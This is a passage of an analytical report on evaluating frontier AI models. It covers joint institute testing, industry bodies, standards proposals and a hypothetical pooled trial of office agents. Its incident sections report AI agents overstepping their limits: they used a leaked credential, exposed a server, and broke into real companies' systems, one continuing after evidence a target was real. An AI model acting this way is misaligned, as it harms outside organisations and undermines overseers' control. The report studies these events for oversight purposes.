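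The American government has become more secretive about its testing. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CAISI will probably continue to evaluate models but may no longer be able to publish its findings. The White House has also drawn up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only a select group of companies would know the details. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later withheld key documents from the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

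Testers have good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. They seem to have less reason to keep secret the rules on who receives the results, since publishing those rules would reveal nothing about how anyone's model works.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

Even when testers publish their scores, one tester's scores can be hard to compare with another's. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, ran into this problem in its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) explains that the teams chose familiar public tests, some of them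 probably too easy for current models, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems, before corrections | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| School maths problems, after corrections | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

For the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet their first scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes. They had set different limits on answer length, and their software extracted the final answer in different ways. If a limit cuts the model off before it states its answer, or the software extracts the wrong number, a correct solution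 counts as a mistake. After corrections, Singapore's score was close to the American one. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American score, a gap larger than the two teams' margins of error combined.

The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams chose to prompt the model differently, not because of errors. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this particular test. The British and Singaporean teams gave it only basic instructions, though Singapore also included four examples. The American score was more than 9 points above the British one. Both scores can be correct, because the American team measured how the model performed with a lot of help and the British team measured how it performed with very little.

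The 9-point gap came entirely from the testers, since the model was the same. A developer would care a great deal about a gap that size between its model and a competitor's. Using one tester for every developer avoids this problem. The alternative is to agree on every setting in advance, and the institutes discussed registering their plans before a test. They also suggested reporting a range of scores obtained with different instructions.

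Nobody had a secret to protect in this exercise, which made the errors much easier to find. Two institutes would presumably need the developer's permission to compare transcripts from an unreleased model in the same way.

The American team also tested the model in 14 languages. It did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had supplied its worked examples only in English, which may have hurt the model's performance in the other languages. Institutes in other countries could help correct this by having native speakers write examples in those languages, and no developer would have to reveal anything more.

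### UK AISI's tests with live internet access

AI agents can act on other computers, so a wrong setting in a test can affect those computers as well as distort the score. In July 2026, UK AISI asked agents to break into simulated computer networks and retrieve a hidden item. It gave them real internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests.

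OpenAI (2026) reports 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved models from a developer that OpenAI does not name. In one of the two GPT-5.6 Sol events, the model used an access credential and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server inside the test reachable from the internet. OpenAI reports no evidence that any real outside system contacted that server.

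During testing, a rival developer's agent had left behind the credential that the model used. Separate staff and files at the institute would not have prevented this, because the credential was on the public internet.

UK AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and had named several systems as off limits, but it had not explained how they could use the internet. It considers this omission a possible cause. The test began on 25 July. Three days later the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI informed OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI published its account the next day.

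### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, tests unreleased models for several developers. In one of its scenarios, a model had to help a dishonest employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a name for the company without realising that it matched a real web address. Internet access was also on by mistake. In most runs the models stayed inside the simulated network, but in a few they attacked the real site.

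On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from one of its own tests and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs, found three incidents connected with Irregular's test environment, and became the first developer to disclose such cases. OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed cases involving Irregular over the following weeks.

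| Developer | Date of disclosure in 2026 | What the models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | 5 August | An outside company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes the six runs behind Anthropic's incidents in more detail. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database that belonged to the company with the matching name and held several hundred rows of data. In another, code from Claude Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application.

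Meta did not name the company its model had entered. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) cites a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the company's internal environment. Google's model was Gemini, and the break-ins took place in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

Irregular has confirmed that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue. The UK AISI events and the Hugging Face break-in were separate. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating the summer's incidents as the same escape repeated several times, noting that OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw. In Irregular's tests, the models didn't have to break out because the connection was already open. That open connection made all of the Irregular cases possible, but the mistaken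 company name explains only some of them, since Anthropic's models also entered two other organisations.

### How far the models were to blame

The companies' accounts differ slightly on who was responsible. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic referred to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which suggests that the two had not properly agreed on the set-up. Irregular accepts that its staff overlooked the real web address and left internet access available. It now plans to document each test's settings and assumptions with the customer beforehand.

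Irregular argues that the incidents show nothing notable about any particular model, because the real site lacked several common protections and most frontier models could have broken into it. Constantin also sees the episode as a problem with a supplier more than as evidence of what the models can do. The testers had also told the models they had no internet access, so a model had some reason to treat whatever it found as part of the exercise.

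That explains how the models reached real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why they continued. According to The Blaze, in all four runs Claude came across evidence that the first company was real, and it continued each time. In two of those runs it reasoned that the company must still be part of the test. A person hired to test a company's security would be expected to stop and ask. The incidents are therefore still useful evidence about the models, but poor evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use.

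### Does a shared tester spread mistakes?

One badly configured environment affected four developers. If each had hired a different tester, the same mistake would probably have affected only one of them. Developers that share a tester therefore can't treat its tests as independent, and a fault in the scoring could distort all their results in the same way. Such a fault would be harder to notice than a break-in, because no outside company would complain.

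In principle, a shared tester should also discover rare problems sooner. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose the rate is one in 10,000 and each of four developers has 5,000 runs. Each developer has about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one incident in its own logs. The tester, with all 20,000 runs, has about an 86 per cent chance, and it can warn all four developers after finding the first.

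Constantin reports that the break-ins happened in May but that Irregular did not inform the developers until late July. Irregular says it took steps to contain the problem after working on it with one of its customers. Having logs from several developers did not help, because nobody had recognised what was in them.

Irregular gives some plausible reasons. It has to run thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. Hacking tests produce suspicious activity by design, so ordinary security software flags most of what the models are supposed to do. The real attacks tended to come late, often after hundreds of steps. Irregular has promised more manual review and an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

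It could also have made the mistake much less dangerous by automatically checking, before each run, whether the environment could reach the internet and whether its invented names matched real addresses. Irregular now recommends rechecking the names, since someone can register a new address at any time. Blocking internet access in every test would be simpler, but Irregular points out that real attackers use the internet, so some tests would become less realistic.

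A second tester could repeat a small sample of the runs. The three institutes showed that comparing two testers' transcripts can expose errors that neither would have noticed alone. Using a second tester would cost more and give another organisation access to an unreleased model, so developers might do it only for tests that could harm outsiders.

### Who tells the public

Irregular knew by late July that several developers had the same problem. The public learned this in stages over the next seven weeks, mostly from the developers. Martin reports that when Irregular was asked in early August whether other clients were affected, it said it was still investigating and could not give further details.

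On 14 August Irregular published its own account, saying it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular says only that "some of the relevant parties" had finished their disclosures, and Google did not confirm its case for another five weeks. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts criticised the account for leaving key questions unanswered, and that the account did not give the total number of incidents. According to The Blaze, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of wording the account so that several break-ins sounded like one.

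Irregular presumably could not name a customer without permission, so the organisation best placed to see the pattern could not fully describe it. Each developer could disclose its own case, but none could say how many others there were. Developers could solve this by letting the tester promptly announce how many customers a fault has affected, without naming them. The owners of the affected systems would need to hear first, and in more detail.

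Both sides have since proposed clearer rules. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share evidence, such as transcripts, after an incident. OpenAI has promised to review how it sets the scope of outside tests, monitors them, approves internet access for them and decides when to stop them, as well as how testers should report incidents. It also plans to discuss common practices with national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers.

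### Evaluators who work inside a company

Some developers have responded to the year's incidents by offering a few outsiders much more access. NPR reports that Accenture's evaluators will have access to Anthropic similar to an employee's, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he is interested in the same arrangement. OpenAI's agreements with four independent evaluators also allow much more than API access.

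Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this approach. Developers have often given outside testers only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for developers, argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A developer may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. And many risks depend on the company's monitoring and on how its staff respond to a warning, which nobody can test by sending prompts to a model. Apollo has a commercial interest because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is convincing.

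Employee-like access might also help evaluators assess models that behave better when they recognise a test. Evaluators could examine how a company's staff use a model in their daily work, so they wouldn't have to rely entirely on staged situations. But they would see only that company's staff, who may use the model very differently from people at a hospital or a bank.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure this new access produces useful results. Irregular, for example, had full access to its own test environment but still missed what the models were doing.

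Evaluators also need enough time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and then received only four, according to NPR. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

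Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, blames the short deadlines on bargaining power. The companies can almost dictate the terms, and an evaluator that objects can lose its access. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Even an evaluator that serves several developers can't insist on a longer test if every developer offers the same few days.

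Embedded evaluators would also make it harder to keep rivals' secrets apart. Someone with an employee's access may learn how a company built its models, what it plans to release next and which problems it has not solved. A firm that worked inside two competitors would need separate teams and probably a waiting period before anyone switched teams. Both teams could still use the same definitions and report the same performance indicators, so outsiders could compare the two companies without either team seeing the other's files.

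## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned standards authority

Outside testers deal with each frontier developer separately. The developers also have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Its job is to identify good safety practice, support research and help companies share information, not to test its members' models. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started planning a second body, which might do its own testing. Later that year, frontier developers promised in Washington and Paris to accept independent assessment.

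### How the Forum is run

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, and their representatives make up the operating board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. It does not lobby. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders also announced plans for an advisory board of people from different backgrounds, but only member companies have seats on the operating board. The airlines' data programme, by contrast, has the regulator and labour organisations on its board.

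The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a model can qualify without being the current best. Applicants must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, support outside evaluations, have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support.

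These conditions help keep out companies that would use other members' warnings but contribute nothing. They also exclude small developers and probably most businesses that use frontier models, though those businesses may be the first to notice when a model fails.

The Frontier Model Forum allocated more than $10 million through a partnership with the AI Safety Fund, partly to develop new safety tests, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

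### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out what it should cover with the companies' technical experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information:

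- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak or a way to corrupt a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

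Suppose one developer discovers a prompt that makes its model explain how to culture a dangerous virus. The developer can send the prompt to its rivals, which try it on their own models and block it if it works. This doesn't show the rivals how the first developer's filters work, but it does show that the filters failed, so the first developer may prefer to fix the problem before telling anyone.

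The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has helped them make their models safer. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which are questions on subjects such as biology that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It considers some of this material too sensitive to publish.

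The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law, but it does not explain how in its update. Sharing a jailbreak should carry little antitrust risk, but a warning about a new capability might reveal a competitor's unreleased model.

Outsiders also can't check how useful the agreement has been, because the update does not show how many warnings there have been, whether every member contributes, or how quickly warnings arrive. Speed matters because a member that would have found a jailbreak by itself after 30 days is exposed for four fewer weeks if it is warned on the second day, but a warning after six weeks doesn't help it. The Forum could publish the total number of warnings and the typical delay without describing any attack.

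The Forum wants to extend the arrangement to companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) suggests that developers could also brief government agencies informally about a new capability or early results from internal tests. The Forum argues that companies need clearer rules and protections before they will share more.

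### From a federal watchdog to a private body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. As Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) explains, the industry funds FINRA, which is not formally part of the government but gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator.

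Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes how the body would work:

1. It would choose benchmarks and set the scores at which a model counts as frontier-class. Models below that level would be exempt.

2. Developers would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release.

3. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It could also check whether models deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards.

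4. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

5. After release, developers would work with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities.

The body would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write secret ones. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before launch. That allows about 21 working days for testing, barely more than the 20 often necessary under AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer could submit its model a week before launch and still comply.

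Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. The new agency would report to the SEC. Fortune (2026) points out that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

AI developers had reasons to welcome a fixed procedure. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and OpenAI had significantly changed another model at the government's request. Both companies considered the interventions excessive. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's proposal, Claims Journal reports.

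The federal plan then stalled. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight while the White House was considering a draft executive order, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it took further action.

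The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their talks before Amodei's essay of 12 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

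No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 4 December 2026. In August, Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work and became chair of Google DeepMind. He planned to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### Would the authority test models itself?

According to 李, the working group plans to give the authority four main functions: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents, defining how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certifying independent auditors. The authority would also decide which models count as frontier.

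The group had not decided whether the authority should run tests. CAISI already tests models from the three companies, but some members doubted that it had enough resources for increasingly complex work and wanted additional tests. Nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

Some duplication could be useful, since the three government institutes that tested Llama found mistakes by comparing their results. But with a second tester, information about unreleased models could be stolen from two places instead of one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article by three former government and policy specialists on AI, warns that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The two testers could reduce the risk by specialising. CAISI could handle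 tests that involve classified information, and the authority could write the common definitions and check that auditors apply them consistently.

The organisers' candidates for scientific adviser, some of whom they had not yet approached, included Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. These choices suggest that it will be hard to find people who know the subject and have no ties to the companies or existing testers.

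A private authority would also lack much of what makes FINRA effective. The SEC backs FINRA, and FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry representatives. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned body's enforcement powers remain undefined. A founding company that disliked a finding might ignore it or threaten to leave.

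Hassabis suggested that his federally overseen body could coordinate a slowdown in development if necessary. A private body that tried to do the same would face serious antitrust problems.

### Who might be left out

李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-source models (which anyone can download) would probably not be in the first round of assessments. The authority might include them later if their models passed its threshold. Hassabis, by contrast, wanted open and closed models from any country to go through the same process, and he wanted open-source representatives on the board.

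Excluding downloadable models could leave a serious gap. A developer can switch off its API if it finds a dangerous fault after release, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore particularly valuable for these models.

Smaller companies might be left out too. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who also opposed an antitrust waiver, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). An open membership policy would weaken his objection only if smaller companies could afford to join and had votes on the standards. The organisers had not decided how membership would work.

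### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report on the authority, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. According to Mondaq, the companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. (Alignment here means whether a model behaves as intended.)

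2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.

4. An independent committee of the board oversees both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing its model. A company could have good procedures for recording failures and still sell a model that fails often. The accord also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, how to test, or what the board must do after a bad result. Companies choose their own auditors and don't have to publish the reports.

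CNA (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for controls that monitor alignment, including checks that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

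The timetable gives companies a month to hire an auditor before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have little to measure a company against at first. The board committee could also meet before anyone has audited much. The first reviews will probably show whether companies have set up the arrangements, but not whether the arrangements work.

The accord leaves open whether it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Tam notes in *United States* that several bills in Congress would require independent audits, though none has become law. But Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

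### The Paris commitments

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a remote meeting on AI security with governments and technology companies. Libnanews (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed a joint text. Developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models. The participants also supported independent assessments, which should cover malicious use and loss of control.

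Non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. This goes further than the White House accord, which allows an auditor's findings to remain private. The directory's value will depend on who decides which results are sensitive. There is good reason to withhold details of how to exploit a model, but a developer might also want to withhold an embarrassing failure rate.

The French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Governments differ on how closely to coordinate. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered UK AISI's expertise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges but stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

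### The argument over self-regulation

Hassabis favors an industry-funded body mainly because AI changes quickly and testing it takes expensive computers and scarce experts. A specialist body could update its tests every few months and pay enough to attract those experts. The idea also has support outside Google. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all want outside testing before release and a single governing system, with bodies that can limit access to models they consider too dangerous.

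The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar case for the White House accord. It argues that outside auditors may find flaws in a company's procedures before they cause harm, and that voluntary commitments can adapt more easily than detailed regulations. It also suggests that the FTC could act against a company that breaks a public promise. A definite promise, such as to hire an auditor by a certain date, would be easier to enforce than a promise to have "robust" controls. But Cato also asks who would judge whether a company's controls are robust, and objects that smaller companies had no say in the commitments.

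Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that self-regulatory bodies could have a limited role but argues that they can never be the whole system (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, 2026). He wants regulation that does not benefit a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also said self-regulation is not enough for AI.

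The Council on Foreign Relations article gives a more specific warning from finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and this conflict of interest undermined public trust in the ratings. An AI standards body that depends on the companies it assesses would face a similar conflict. The article therefore proposes that neutral, non-industry money should pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. If someone outside the industry were willing to fund the standards, this would answer much of Steele's objection and still use the industry's money for the most expensive part.

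*Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for stronger guardrails, pointing to their own recent decisions to pause testing and releases. Those pauses show that a company can restrain itself, but a voluntary system also has to work for the company least willing to do so.

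### How much of this concerns models in real use?

None of these arrangements provides for a pooled deployment test. The Forum's agreement covers part of what such a test would involve, because members can share information about attacks on products already in use. But its examples mostly concern deliberate attacks and large-scale harm. An AI assistant that occasionally gives a patient the wrong dose would not fit them well, even if several companies' models made the same mistake.

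The White House accord covers deployment more broadly, since each company must monitor its models' behaviour after release. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. But so far each can choose its own measures, and nobody has to combine the results.

Hassabis's proposed assessments would mostly take place before release. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that a certificate issued at one moment is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. If a developer updates its model a week after the model passes, users get a version that nobody outside the company has tested.

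The planned authority's rules on incident reports might eventually provide comparable information from real use. Suppose one developer reports 12 serious incidents in 3 billion conversations and another reports 6 in 500 million. The first has twice as many incidents but a much lower rate, 4 per billion conversations compared with 12. To compare them fairly, the authority would need a common definition of an incident and both developers' usage figures.

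## Whether frontier AI developers could pool deployment tests

Rivals in the earlier cases settled the same five questions in very different ways.

| Case | Who governed | Who held the data | What left each company | After a bad result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | The members; the Defense Department approved yearly plans | The consortium, for machine tests; each member, for its own processes | Engineers on loan and experience with suppliers' machines | The supplier worked on the fault with SEMATECH's engineers | Members and the Defense Department, about half each |
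| L3Pilot | The project's partners | Each car maker and its research partner; a shared database, for indicators | Indicators and short descriptions of events, without names | Only the maker and its research partner could trace it | The EU, just over half |
| I-SPY 2 | A non-profit sponsor, with an independent panel to choose drugs | The sponsor | The drug and its safety information | Researchers stopped giving the drug to new patients | Drug companies contributed |
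| ASIAS | A board of regulators, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour groups | MITRE, a non-profit | Flight records and staff reports, without names | A joint safety team decided whether anyone should act | The regulator |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Each company, for its own tests | The company doing the testing | API access with some filters relaxed | The companies exchanged findings, then published them | Presumably each company, for its own tests |

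Singapore's sandbox and Britain's AI Live Testing are missing because each company there tests alone.

Competitors contributed to all four industrial programmes for years. In each, the organisers agreed on common methods, a consortium, research partner or non-profit kept the companies' secrets from one another, and a public body helped to pay or took part. Participants also benefited, for example by getting a better machine, a cheaper evaluation of a drug or an average to compare themselves with. OpenAI and Anthropic completed a single exercise without most of these arrangements, but their results were hard to compare.

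The programmes were weakest at dealing with bad results. Only I-SPY 2 had numerical rules, set in advance, for ending a product's part in the test. ASIAS had data on close encounters between aircraft over the Potomac, but it had no agreed definition of a close encounter and no power to make anyone act. A test of AI agents would need a rule like I-SPY 2's, because an agent can keep doing damage until someone switches it off.

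### A trial in thirty offices

Suppose developers A, B and C each enter a joint trial with an AI agent they already sell. Thirty offices volunteer, including accounting firms, charities and university departments. For 12 weeks, the agents process invoices, arrange meetings, update records and reply to customers. Each agent handles 100 tasks at every office, or 3,000 in all. A neutral intermediary runs the trial under a separate contract with each developer. A board representing the developers, the offices and a public body approves the plan, and the developers share the cost.

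The intermediary first tries the agents in a simulation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes this kind of screening for customer service agents. Batches of 100 simulated runs took less than ten minutes and exposed failed attempts to use software tools. But the simulator returned a made-up response whenever an agent tried to change something, so it didn't test side effects or lasting changes, which the office trial would test.

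During the trial, software sorts incoming tasks into groups of three similar ones and randomly assigns one to each agent, so staff can't save the easy invoices for the agent they like best. Staff aren't told which agent did the work, though they may recognize the agent by its writing style.

An invoice can be paid only once, so comparing three agents on the same payment requires copies of the office's files. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, uses a similar method. It replays identical faults under each condition and bases the comparison only on cases where the outcomes differ. Suppose agents A and B both attempt 200 copied tasks. A alone fails 14 of them and B alone fails 4. The other 182 tasks, which both agents pass or both fail, don't affect the comparison. If the two agents were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur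 only about 3 per cent of the time.

The developers also need to agree on what counts as an incident:

| Grade | Definition | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Staff catch the mistake before it has any effect | A draft reply gives the wrong date | Count it |
| Moderate | The mistake changes a record or reaches an outsider, but staff can undo it | A client gets an invitation to someone else's meeting | Count it, and stop the agent if the count reaches an agreed limit |
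| Serious | The agent loses money, discloses confidential information, destroys records or exceeds its permissions | The agent opens a payroll file it was told to leave alone | Stop the agent at every office immediately |

Software can detect some of these, such as a deleted file, but others need judgement. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) combines fixed rules with an AI judge and reports how often the judge called a run safe when the rules had found damage. In the office trial, people who don't know which developer's agent was involved could settle such disagreements. They would count refusals separately, so that an agent can't get a clean record by declining difficult work.

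The intermediary logs each task's instructions, the agent's actions, the outcome and the model's version and settings. It doesn't need weights, code or the model's private reasoning. Each developer receives its own agent's logs after the offices remove confidential details. The intermediary keeps the full logs for a year in case of a dispute and then deletes them.

The public sees the number of tasks and the combined number of incidents of each grade. Each developer also sees its own figures. The offices and a government testing institute learn which developer's agent caused each serious incident, because they may need to act on it. Customers would find named results for every developer more useful, and I-SPY 2 published results by name. But drug companies have patents, and AI developers might refuse to be named. The developers should decide before the first task whether to publish results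 by name.

The stopping rule for moderate incidents needs a numerical threshold. Suppose the developers accept a rate of 1 per cent, and the intermediary stops any agent with at least nine moderate incidents in its first 300 tasks. An agent with a true rate of 1 per cent would reach that limit less than 0.5 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 4 per cent would reach it about 85 per cent of the time. A stopped agent leaves the trial, but its developer can still sell it elsewhere, because an agreement among the developers to withdraw it could breach antitrust law.

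A test may harm an office's customers, who never joined it. A contract between the developers and the office can't take away those customers' right to claim compensation, but it can set out who ultimately pays. The developer could pay when its agent exceeds its permissions, the office when its staff ignore a warning, and the intermediary when it sets up the test wrongly, as Irregular did. Shared insurance could compensate a harmed customer before the parties agree on who is responsible. To keep possible losses small enough to insure, the agents could have a spending limit, be unable to delete anything permanently, and be allowed to contact only people on a list.

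### What a clean record proves

Suppose A's agent completes all 3,000 tasks without a serious incident. If its true incident rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. We can therefore be 95 per cent confident that A's rate is no higher than about one in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same rule to AI safety tests. For a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers, the upper bound is one in 174.

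If B's and C's agents also have clean records, the pool contains 9,000 clean tasks and the bound on the average rate falls to one in 3,000. But an average of one in 3,000 is also what you get if A's rate is one in 1,000 and the others' rates are zero. In symbols, a clean trial with *n* tasks per agent gives

*p*_A + *p*_B + *p*_C ≤ 3/*n*

so the average is at most 1/*n*, but any one of the three could still be as high as 3/*n*. A's own tasks had already established that limit. Pooling helps someone who wants to know about office agents in general, such as a regulator or insurer, much more than someone deciding whether to buy A's.

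These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but an agent that misunderstands one office's filing system will probably misunderstand it again. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each cluster and *ρ* measures how alike they are. With 100 tasks per office and a *ρ* of 0.02, the divisor is about 3. The 3,000 tasks are then equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, and the upper bound on A's rate rises to roughly one in 335. Spreading the same 3,000 tasks over 100 offices would lower it to about one in 630. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it suggests that recruiting more offices is better than giving each office more tasks.

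*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns against counting repeated attempts at one task as independent trials. It also points out that nobody can interpret a reported failure rate of zero without knowing the number of attempts.

Even a bound of one in 1,000 may not reassure an office with 50,000 tasks a year, since it allows for up to 50 serious incidents. To bring the bound below one in 10,000, each agent would need about 30,000 clean tasks, ten times as many as in the trial.

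### What pooling adds for companies with millions of users

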